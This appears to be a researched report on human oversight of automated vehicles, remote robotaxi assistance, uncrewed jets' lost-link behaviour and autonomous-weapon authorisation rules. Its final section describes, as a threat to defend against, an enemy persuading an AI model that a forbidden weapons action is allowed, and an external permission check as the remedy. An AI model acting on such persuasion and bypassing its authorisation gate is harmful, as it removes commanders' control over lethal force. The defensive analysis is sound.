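*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve as drivers get more time than they need to take over, but worsen when the allowance becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The review proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. That would help at a motorway exit, where the car can choose when to ask, but not when roadworks appear without warning and there is no extra time to give. The prediction would also have to be accurate for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to study.

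Some cars on the road give the driver almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars at the limits of their steering functions. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

How quickly a driver responds is also a poor guide to what happens next. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers using Level 2 systems on real roads, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was simply keeping to a lane or following another car. Most of these takeovers began without a request, so they timed them from the moment the system switched off. In 2,031 cases the car was then closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time left before a collision, if neither vehicle changed speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the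 switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, this time reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

The data show that the danger can still be growing after the driver has taken control. A test that ends when the driver first touches the brake misses that period. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, however, so some further narrowing is expected, and the data cannot show what the automation would have done instead.

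### What a driver monitor can miss

A Level 2 car has to check that the driver is paying attention, not just available. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that show how hard this is. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars driving hands-free under Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph (113 km/h). Three people in the stationary vehicles died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

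The driver was the main protection in this situation. Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at that speed at night.

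A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gave an alert, and it escalated to braking if the driver kept ignoring the alert. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

In San Antonio, the driver was looking back and forth between the road and the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. The camera's record of the last five seconds was:

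| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver spent one second in five looking at the road, but the monitor classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The car alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

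The monitor failed differently in Philadelphia. It recorded the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but its one photograph showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there, the monitor consistently recorded him as looking at the road. The camera sat below the phone and faced the driver, so it could not capture what was blocking the driver's view. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, and the monitor could not detect impairment.

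Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, has better rules. It gives its top ratings only to cars whose monitors alert the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after glances that add up to 10 seconds in any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver had exceeded the 10-second total, and none of his last three glances at the road would have reset it. The programme also expects monitors to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel. The NTSB asked the US road-safety regulator to require similar abilities and asked Ford to add them to its new cars. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one driver was drunk.

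An alert earlier in the drive might have changed the outcome in San Antonio, though the driver had already gone back to looking at the screen after two alerts. The Philadelphia fault also matters for Level 3, because Regulation 157 lets a car hand over control when the driver is holding the wheel and appears to be looking at the road. With a camera placed like Ford's, the car could hand control to somebody who was looking at a phone.

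### Level 3 cars on sale

Few manufacturers have sold or leased a car that lets the driver stop watching the road. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with such a system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW offered a similar system on its 7 Series from 2024. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class and focused on a more capable Level 2 system.

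In December 2025, by contrast, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for use on designated roads. Changan's model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing, and the one from BAIC's Arcfox brand may do so at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in 10 seconds, so if the driver is slow to take over, it travels much less far in the meantime than it would at the 130 km/h that the UN rules allow.

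Level 3 cars are commercially difficult because they need most of the expensive parts of a car that can drive without a human backup, but give their owners free time only on certain roads and at certain speeds. A good Level 2 system works in many more places, but the driver must supervise it, which the BlueCruise drivers failed to do.

### Safety pilots

Military test teams also use people as fallbacks, but under different conditions. When AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, safety pilots on board had a switch to disengage the agent. Automatic monitors could also disengage it if the aircraft exceeded set limits. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, said the pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

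That result is encouraging for the agents, but it covers few planned engagements and does not count automatic disengagements. It also does not measure how well the pilots would have performed as a fallback, because they did not have to act as one.

The US Air Force's VENOM project is fitting autonomy software to ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the software and start or stop particular algorithms during a flight. The pilot can stop one algorithm without taking over the whole aircraft, which gives them more selective control than the motorway driver has.

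A safety pilot watches continuously, and so is closer to a Level 2 driver than to a Level 3 one. Unlike the driver, the pilot has trained for the task, knows what the test will involve and watches for a short time, so results from safety pilots cannot justify relying on a driver in the same role. A safety pilot can also pass out, like the student Auto GCAS rescued.

### A fallback with no failure rate

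Engineers who include a computer in a safety calculation have to state how often it fails, but there is no agreed failure rate for a person answering a takeover request. Regulation 157 requires "sufficient time" for a safe handover without specifying what proportion of drivers must manage it. ISO 26262 comes closer by classing a hazard according to whether at least 99 per cent, or at least 90 per cent, of drivers could avoid harm, but these bands are broad and are not measurements of how drivers respond after watching a film.

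How often people mishandle takeover requests makes a large difference. Suppose a car issues a request every 10 hours. If people mishandle one in 100, a handover fails every 1,000 hours; if they mishandle one in 10,000, one fails every 100,000 hours. Existing experiments can't show which rate is closer to the truth. Even if one driver in ten would fail, a test with 20 people would have a 12 per cent chance of producing no failures. Participants also know they are in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang point out, and probably expect something to happen.

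A single figure would in any case combine two different failures. In the first, the driver doesn't respond and the car stops by itself. In the second, the driver grabs the wheel, looks ahead and then swerves into the next lane. The system registers this as a successful takeover, so the planned stop never begins. Emergency braking may still help, but the regulation's main fallback covers only the first failure.

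A human fallback is useful because people can handle situations the system was not designed for. A driver can follow a police officer's hand signals through an accident scene or decide whether a flooded lane is passable. With a driver ready to take over, a car can drive itself on motorways before it can handle every other kind of road. The case for a fallback is even stronger in flight testing, where a trained pilot on board lets a team try an agent that nobody would yet trust to fly alone.

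The argument against handing control back is that the person has to take over at the hardest moments with the least preparation. The NTSB cites decades of research in several industries that found people are poorly suited to monitoring automation, and every Level 2 crash it had previously investigated involved an inattentive or distracted driver who relied too much on the system. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because drivers get fewer requests to take over and so less practice. A designer can also use the person to fill a gap in the safety case that would be expensive to fill with hardware, leaving that person with a responsibility they cannot meet.

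For Level 3 cars, the argument against handing control back to a person is stronger. The regulation already requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. If that stop is safe enough to use whenever a driver is asleep, the car needs a driver only to continue the journey, not for safety. If it isn't, relying on a driver whose reliability is unknown hides the problem. Severe faults are the exception, because the car may be unable to complete its stop, and a person with a working brake pedal could still stop it.

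Level 2 cars can't do without a human driver. BlueCruise needed a driver who would notice a stationary car while travelling at 70 mph, so Ford's choices are to monitor the driver much better, improve what the car can detect, or limit the speeds and roads on which it drives hands-free.

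## Safe stops, lost links and remote supervisors

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its driving system must itself find a safe place to stop. An uncrewed jet cannot stop until it lands. People often supervise both remotely, over a data connection that may fail just when their help is needed.

### How a car stops itself

A car reaches a minimal risk condition in four steps. It detects that it should not continue, chooses where to stop, warns other road users as it slows, and remains stopped until someone determines that it can move again.

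Some reasons for stopping are easy to detect. A computer that fails usually stops sending messages, and a driver who ignores a takeover request leaves the wheel untouched. Damage is harder to detect, because a camera knocked out of alignment by a bump may keep sending clear pictures of slightly the wrong place.

Where the car should stop depends on what still works.

| Choice | What must still work | Main danger |
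|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, steering and forward sensors | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Stop on the shoulder | Side and rear sensors as well, and the shoulder must be free | A collision while changing lanes |
| Continue to an exit | Nearly everything, for several minutes | A second failure on the way |

Whether a car should stop or drive on after a failure can depend on the cause, so the car must be able to detect the cause to choose well. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car's radar fails three minutes before an exit. If the car stops in its lane and waits for a recovery crew, the chance that another vehicle hits it is 1 in 1,000. If it drives on, the chance of a second, dangerous failure is 1 in 10,000 per minute, or about 1 in 3,300 by the exit, so driving on is roughly three times safer. But if the radar failed because a collision crushed the front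 of the car, the chance of a second failure might be 1 in 100 per minute, which would make driving on about 30 times more dangerous than stopping.

UN Regulation 157 requires the motorway car to turn on its hazard lights when the stopping manoeuvre begins. Once the car is stationary, the lights stay on, the system switches off, and the car may not move away without input from a person. A driverless taxi has no such person on board, so its operator has to decide when it may move, either by checking camera images or by sending a crew.

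### A fallback that caused harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

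Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the driving system had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of the lane after a side impact. The system had also stopped tracking the woman, although a camera on the side of the car still showed her legs.

The fault lay in how the system chose to pull over. It relied on its own incorrect reconstruction of the collision, and nothing checked for a person under the car before it moved. Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. San Francisco's fire department had also complained for months that driverless cars were blocking its engines.

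Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after more kinds of crash. This removes the danger seen in San Francisco, but a car that has only brushed a bollard may now block a lane until somebody has checked it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because of how the company had reported it.

### When an aircraft loses its link

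An uncrewed aircraft that loses its data connection may still be working perfectly, but its supervisor can no longer oversee it. Engineers and operators therefore choose its response before take-off. The aircraft usually continues its flight for a short time, because many interruptions last only seconds, and then takes one of four actions.

| Action | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
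| Hold: circle at a set point | The link will probably return and the airspace is reserved | Other aircraft cross the area, or fuel is low |
| Return to base | The route home is clear | The route crosses airliners or air defences that cannot identify the aircraft |
| Land elsewhere | The aircraft cannot reach its base | The other airfield is busy or cannot support an automatic landing |
| End the flight: crash on purpose in a chosen place | The aircraft is about to leave an empty test range | People live below |

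Fuel limits how long the aircraft can wait before switching to another action. A jet 200 km from base, flying at 600 km/h, needs 20 minutes to get home and, say, another 10 to land. With fuel for 45 minutes, it can hold for 15. If a headwind cuts its speed over the ground to 480 km/h, the trip takes 25 minutes and it can hold for only 10. The flight software has to keep repeating this calculation because a fixed holding time could leave the jet without enough fuel to get home.

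No single response to a lost link is safe everywhere. Over a reserved test range, an aircraft can circle without endangering anyone. Near an airport, a circling jet could block the approach, and air traffic controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. They can do so only if they know what it will do next, so flying a predictable route matters more there than finding the best one. In the United States, the aircraft can set its transponder to code 7400 to tell controllers that it has lost its link.

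In combat, an enemy may jam the link. If every jet flies home when jammed, the enemy can cancel a mission with a radio transmitter, but if the jets continue, nobody supervises them. A jet could keep flying its assigned route but lose its authority to take on new tasks, though consent to fire would need separate rules. This would preserve some of the mission while limiting what an unsupervised program can do.

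The planned response to a lost link can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning as planned, and it entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force used another aircraft to shoot down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers over Afghanistan because the drone had stopped responding and was about to leave the country's airspace.

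The autopilot fault that destroyed a YFQ-42A in April 2026 also matters for lost-link planning, although General Atomics does not mention a lost link. Holding, returning and landing elsewhere all rely on the autopilot, so a jet whose autopilot miscalculates its balance cannot do any of them safely, whether or not its link works. The crash happened at General Atomics' airport in California and injured nobody. Defense One (2026) reports that test flights resumed nearly seven weeks later.

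### Remote driving and remote assistance

A remote driver steers and brakes through the data link, so any delay in the link delays the steering and braking. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second. If video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the driver and commands take 150 milliseconds to return, the car moves more than 4 metres before it can respond to what the video shows. The driver's reaction time adds to that distance.

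A remote assistant decides only how to answer the questions a car sends it, while the car keeps control of its own driving, including steering.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who do not watch the cars continuously and whose advice the driving system can reject. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) goes further, stating that Aurora's driverless lorries must remain safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

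In practice, companies differ on what remote staff may do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Democratic US senator Edward J. Markey, draws on letters from seven companies. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) to leave a traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (February 2026) reported that this had happened only in training. May Mobility, according to its letter, lets assistants approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. The car needs this approval to gain the extra authority, and its driving system must still validate each manoeuvre.

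All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But according to the senator's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

The incident shows a limit to letting a car reject advice. A car can easily reject an instruction to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but it requests help when it cannot interpret a scene, which is when it is least able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A second assistant could confirm answers to the riskiest questions, though this would double the work of answering them.

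Markey's office also criticises the speed of the connections and the use of staff abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and they must hold a local driving licence but don't need a US one. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds and Zoox 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

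The extra tenth of a second is weak evidence against overseas assistance. It is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a scene, and it makes little difference when the car is already stationary. It would matter more if the scene changed after the camera recorded it, as when a bus driver extends a stop sign. The concern about licences is stronger, since traffic laws differ between countries. The office does not show that either the delay or the lack of a US licence caused the school bus error.

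### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Some Waymo taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, where they blocked other vehicles and sometimes each other.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the street for an answer. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

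The legal scholar Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that requests exceeded the assistants' capacity, but also considers that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo's account, published three days after the outage, supports the capacity explanation. The network may have contributed too, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone service. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

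Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It said it would now send cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews.

Giving the cars this information should reduce the number of questions, but it also transfers some decisions from people to software. The safety of this change depends on how often the assistants used to refuse. The question added little protection if they approved nearly every request, but if they refused one in 50, removing it could put a car into the path of another vehicle. The figure of 7,000 counts only completed crossings, so it doesn't show how often the assistants refused.

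The stalled cars also raise the question of what counts as Level 4. J3016 classifies a driving system as Level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, but it sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. Smith has argued for four years that it should. In his view, a car belongs at Level 4 if it either keeps moving safely while it waits for help or finds a suitable place to stop, but arguably at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not.

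### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and an assistant takes one minute to answer each question. On an ordinary day, each car sends 0.5 questions an hour. In a power cut, 300 of the cars send 10 an hour each, and the other 700 still send 0.5.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per hour | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 300 × 10 + 700 × 0.5 = 3,350 |
| Assistants kept busy | 500 ÷ 60 ≈ 8 | 3,350 ÷ 60 ≈ 56 |

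Less than a third of the fleet has raised the workload almost sevenfold. The numbers in the bottom row also include no spare capacity. If questions arrive at random and vary in length around the one-minute average, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 68 seconds on an ordinary day with nine assistants and 3 seconds with twelve.

A company with twelve assistants would seem to have enough staff in normal conditions, but not during a power cut. Suppose each car stops while it waits for an answer and asks questions only while driving, and the assistants answer questions in the order they arrive. If the power cut lasts long enough, the average wait settles at about 33 minutes, with around 400 cars stopped. About 150 of these would be outside the affected district, because their questions, though rare, join the same queue. The company could reduce the disruption by giving priority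 to cars that block others, but this requires software that tracks the whole fleet. Smith doubts that a system designed to treat each car separately could do this easily.

Reducing the number of questions would help more than a modest increase in staff. If better information about the outage cut the rate in the affected district from 10 questions an hour to 2, the company would need 16 assistants instead of 56.

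Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At one minute per question, they could answer at most 4,200 questions an hour, or 1.4 per car. That looks like more than enough for the example's ordinary rate but too few for its emergency rate. The real rates are unknown, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help.

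### One pilot and several jets

Military aviation faces a similar problem, with fewer supervisors. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an unmanned YFQ-44A in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave broad orders and the unmanned jet's software worked out how to carry them out. ExecutiveGov says that the pilot controlled a single YFQ-44A and describes its actions only as "dynamic flight maneuvers" and simulated combat tasks.

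The flight is evidence that a pilot can direct one of these jets from another cockpit without flying it by hand. An F-22 pilot had already used a tablet to direct an older uncrewed jet, the MQ-20, in October 2025. Neither flight shows how many jets a pilot could supervise while also flying and fighting. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Anduril executive Jason Levin told reporters in October 2025 that the company planned autonomous flights with several drones and with a crewed fighter. Soha's *Phi công F-22 lần đầu điều khiển UAV chiến đấu YFQ-44A Fury* reports that the US Air Force intends one aircraft to control several drones at once.

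As a rough estimate, if a pilot supervises four jets, each needing six 20-second decisions an hour, the work takes 8 minutes an hour. If a fight begins and each jet needs one decision a minute, the pilot would have 80 seconds of work every minute. A taxi company can call in more assistants, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter has no one else aboard. The software must therefore refer fewer decisions to the pilot during a fight, when a wrong decision can do the most damage, or another crew must share the work.

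The F-22 also limits its radio transmissions to avoid detection. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* notes that these limits have hampered its communications even with other crewed aircraft. An F-22 pilot might deliberately stay silent for minutes at a time. An uncrewed partner that turned for home after every silence would be useless, so its software would need to distinguish a planned silence from a lost link, perhaps using a duration agreed beforehand for each silence.

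### What a vehicle approval leaves out

Type approval and airworthiness approval assess a vehicle's design. In the staffing example, the cars have the same design on both days and could pass the same tests. The danger comes from the number of cars in the affected district, the state of the phone network and the number of people on shift. A company could halve its staff or triple its fleet the day after approval without changing the cars.

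One solution is to make each vehicle safe even when no remote supervisor answers, as Aurora says its lorries are. An authority can test this on one vehicle by cutting its link. But that test would miss the danger of many vehicles stopping at once. If 400 cars all pull over together, the street may have room for only the first few.

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings. The office has announced a bill covering remote assistants' location and qualifications, link delays and reporting. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, also called for regulation after the power cut, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Limits on delay and rules on licences would not have prevented the backlog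 in San Francisco. Mandatory reporting could help more if it included how often cars request help, since an authority cannot check a company's staffing without that number.

Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, want developers, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. An authority could make such a plan a condition of approval by requiring a drill in which a third of the fleet requests help at once while part of the network is down. The company would have to repeat the drill whenever its fleet grew or its staffing fell beyond agreed limits.

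## Authority to use weapons

An uncrewed jet that loses its link can often fly home on its own software, but that does not mean it is allowed to fire. Air forces authorize the use of weapons separately from flight because a commander who uses a weapon intends to cause harm. Safety engineers normally count any injury as a failure, but a missile that destroys an enemy aircraft and kills its pilot has worked as designed. Engineers therefore have to judge a weapon by whether it harms only targets that the commander meant to attack and that the law allows.

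The rules for using weapons, unlike those for flying, come from the law of war and from military orders. Under the law of war, forces may attack only fighters and military objects, and must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Rules of engagement are orders that narrow this further for one operation, and commanders can change them at short notice. When a ceasefire begins, for example, a jet's flight software keeps the same authority, but nobody may send the jet to attack.

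Road vehicles have no counterpart to this gate. No driver, manufacturer or regulator ever gives a car permission to hit somebody.

### What "appropriate" judgment requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main American rules and divides weapons into semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised ones. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first edition in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

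The Department has never defined "appropriate". US diplomats at the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander may exercise judgment beforehand, for example by choosing what a weapon will search for, where and for how long, so a person need not approve every shot.

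Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to do so.

The 2012 edition also barred uncrewed vehicles with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and attacking, after losing contact, any target that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition does not state this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to the same result. If the jet carries only such weapons, it may not treat a pilot's silence as consent to a new target.

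### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before units receive it for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the development review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the fielding review.

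The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Except for the semi-autonomous weapons, these four kinds may act only against equipment. All four still need ordinary acquisition approval, testing and a legal review.

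The same jet could fall on either side of the line, depending on what its designers intend it to do.

| What the jet may do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at one aircraft that a pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fire at the members of one formation that a pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fire at any hostile fighter it finds in its airspace | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
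| Shoot down missiles heading for the crewed fighter while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Probably not |

A jet built with all four modes would need both reviews, even if commanders rarely used the autonomous mode. The second row depends on the directive's term "specific target group", which covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft.

Just Security gives an example of how that distinction can be unclear. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the software does much of the selecting, although a person chose the original formation.

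A weapon's category depends as much on how it is meant to be used as on what it can do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and follow targets and carry out a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Changing that procedure could therefore change a weapon's category without any new hardware. To guard against this, the directive bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior approvals.

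A weapon that has passed review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision for giving notice of such waivers.

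CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A program on the ground might choose the target, rank it and propose the attack, while the missile only flies to it. Reviewers who examined only the missile would miss most of the decisions.

### What testing must show

The reviewers check the weapon's design and test plans before development begins. Before the weapon is fielded, they need results from tests that cover realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and that look for unanticipated behaviour. Engineers must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must find its controls and displays easy to understand, and someone must be ready to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

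The directive requires stronger evidence when an "unintended engagement" would do more damage, but it sets no fixed threshold. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, and civilian damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. Designers must reduce the risk of such engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's aims.

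Monitoring after fielding may be hard to ensure. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Three of the 10 officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors were checking projects against a 2021 memo rather than the directive. Still, the directive's reviewers would have to reject an autonomous weapon if its managers gave that answer just before fielding.

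### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV ran its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the PACT scale for fighter cockpits, that is the step from level 3, where the computer waits for authorisation, to level 4, where it acts unless someone stops it.

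The chapter also raises the possibility that fast-moving wars will require completely autonomous systems, but it authorises no weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and under it commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

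In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. The revised directive must ensure that the military adopts AI systems deliberately and that those systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum leaves open whether the phrase about appropriate human judgment should stay.

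NSPM-11 also limits software suppliers' control over military AI. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A supplier's veto might keep the military from using unreliable software prematurely, but it would also give a private company outside the chain of command authority over a military decision.

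The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes detailed plans for a new command for uncrewed forces but does not mention a revision. The Department may have completed one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the 2023 edition is the latest known text.

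Congress has been working on its own version. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
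- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Department to make as much use of autonomous weapons as possible.

These provisions are more specific than the directive, but they are in a committee draft and have no legal force. The draft relies on a testing office to check the weapons, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

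### British and French rules

Britain and France also do not require a person to approve every shot. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on it in advance. The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it has declined to adopt an official definition of the term, which makes these statements hard to check.

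In 2021, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond the limits set by commanders and attack without any human assessment of the situation. It accepted weapons that make some decisions by themselves within those limits.

| | United States | Britain | France's ethics committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Appropriate human judgment | Context-appropriate human involvement | Human command sets limits and assesses the situation |
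| Fully autonomous weapons | Allowed after senior review | No intention to develop them | Rejected |
| Control set before launch | Can be enough | Can be enough | Can be enough for partial autonomy |

The French test is the easiest for an engineer to use, because software reviewers can check whether a program could rewrite its own permissions. The American and British wording is easier to apply to different weapons, from a ship's defensive gun to a long-range missile, but testers have less to measure. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" want a stronger safeguard than the American wording, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security points out that "meaningful" is no better defined than "appropriate".

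### A pause that ends in no action

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, argues that the directive sets a requirement but provides no mechanism for meeting it. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, he identifies three problems and proposes a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Software finishes an action before a supervisor can intervene | Hold before a grave action, and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time |
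| An enemy persuades an AI model that a forbidden action is allowed | Check permission in a separate mechanism outside the model, ideally anchored in hardware |
| Steps that look harmless add up to serious harm | Demand stricter consent when the target is more critical |

Suppose the jet's mission autonomy proposes to fire at a contact. A separate program holds the request for a fixed time, say 20 seconds, and prompts the pilot to approve it. If the pilot doesn't respond in that time, the jet doesn't fire. For low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, the jet could act without the pilot's approval. Oktenli would also return decisions to a person when trust in the system's inputs falls.

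Checking permission outside the model is the best-supported part of the proposal. It applies the partitions and runtime monitors that engineers already use for flight, and the checking program can be simple enough to verify. It also lets a military unit limit software that it did not write and cannot inspect.

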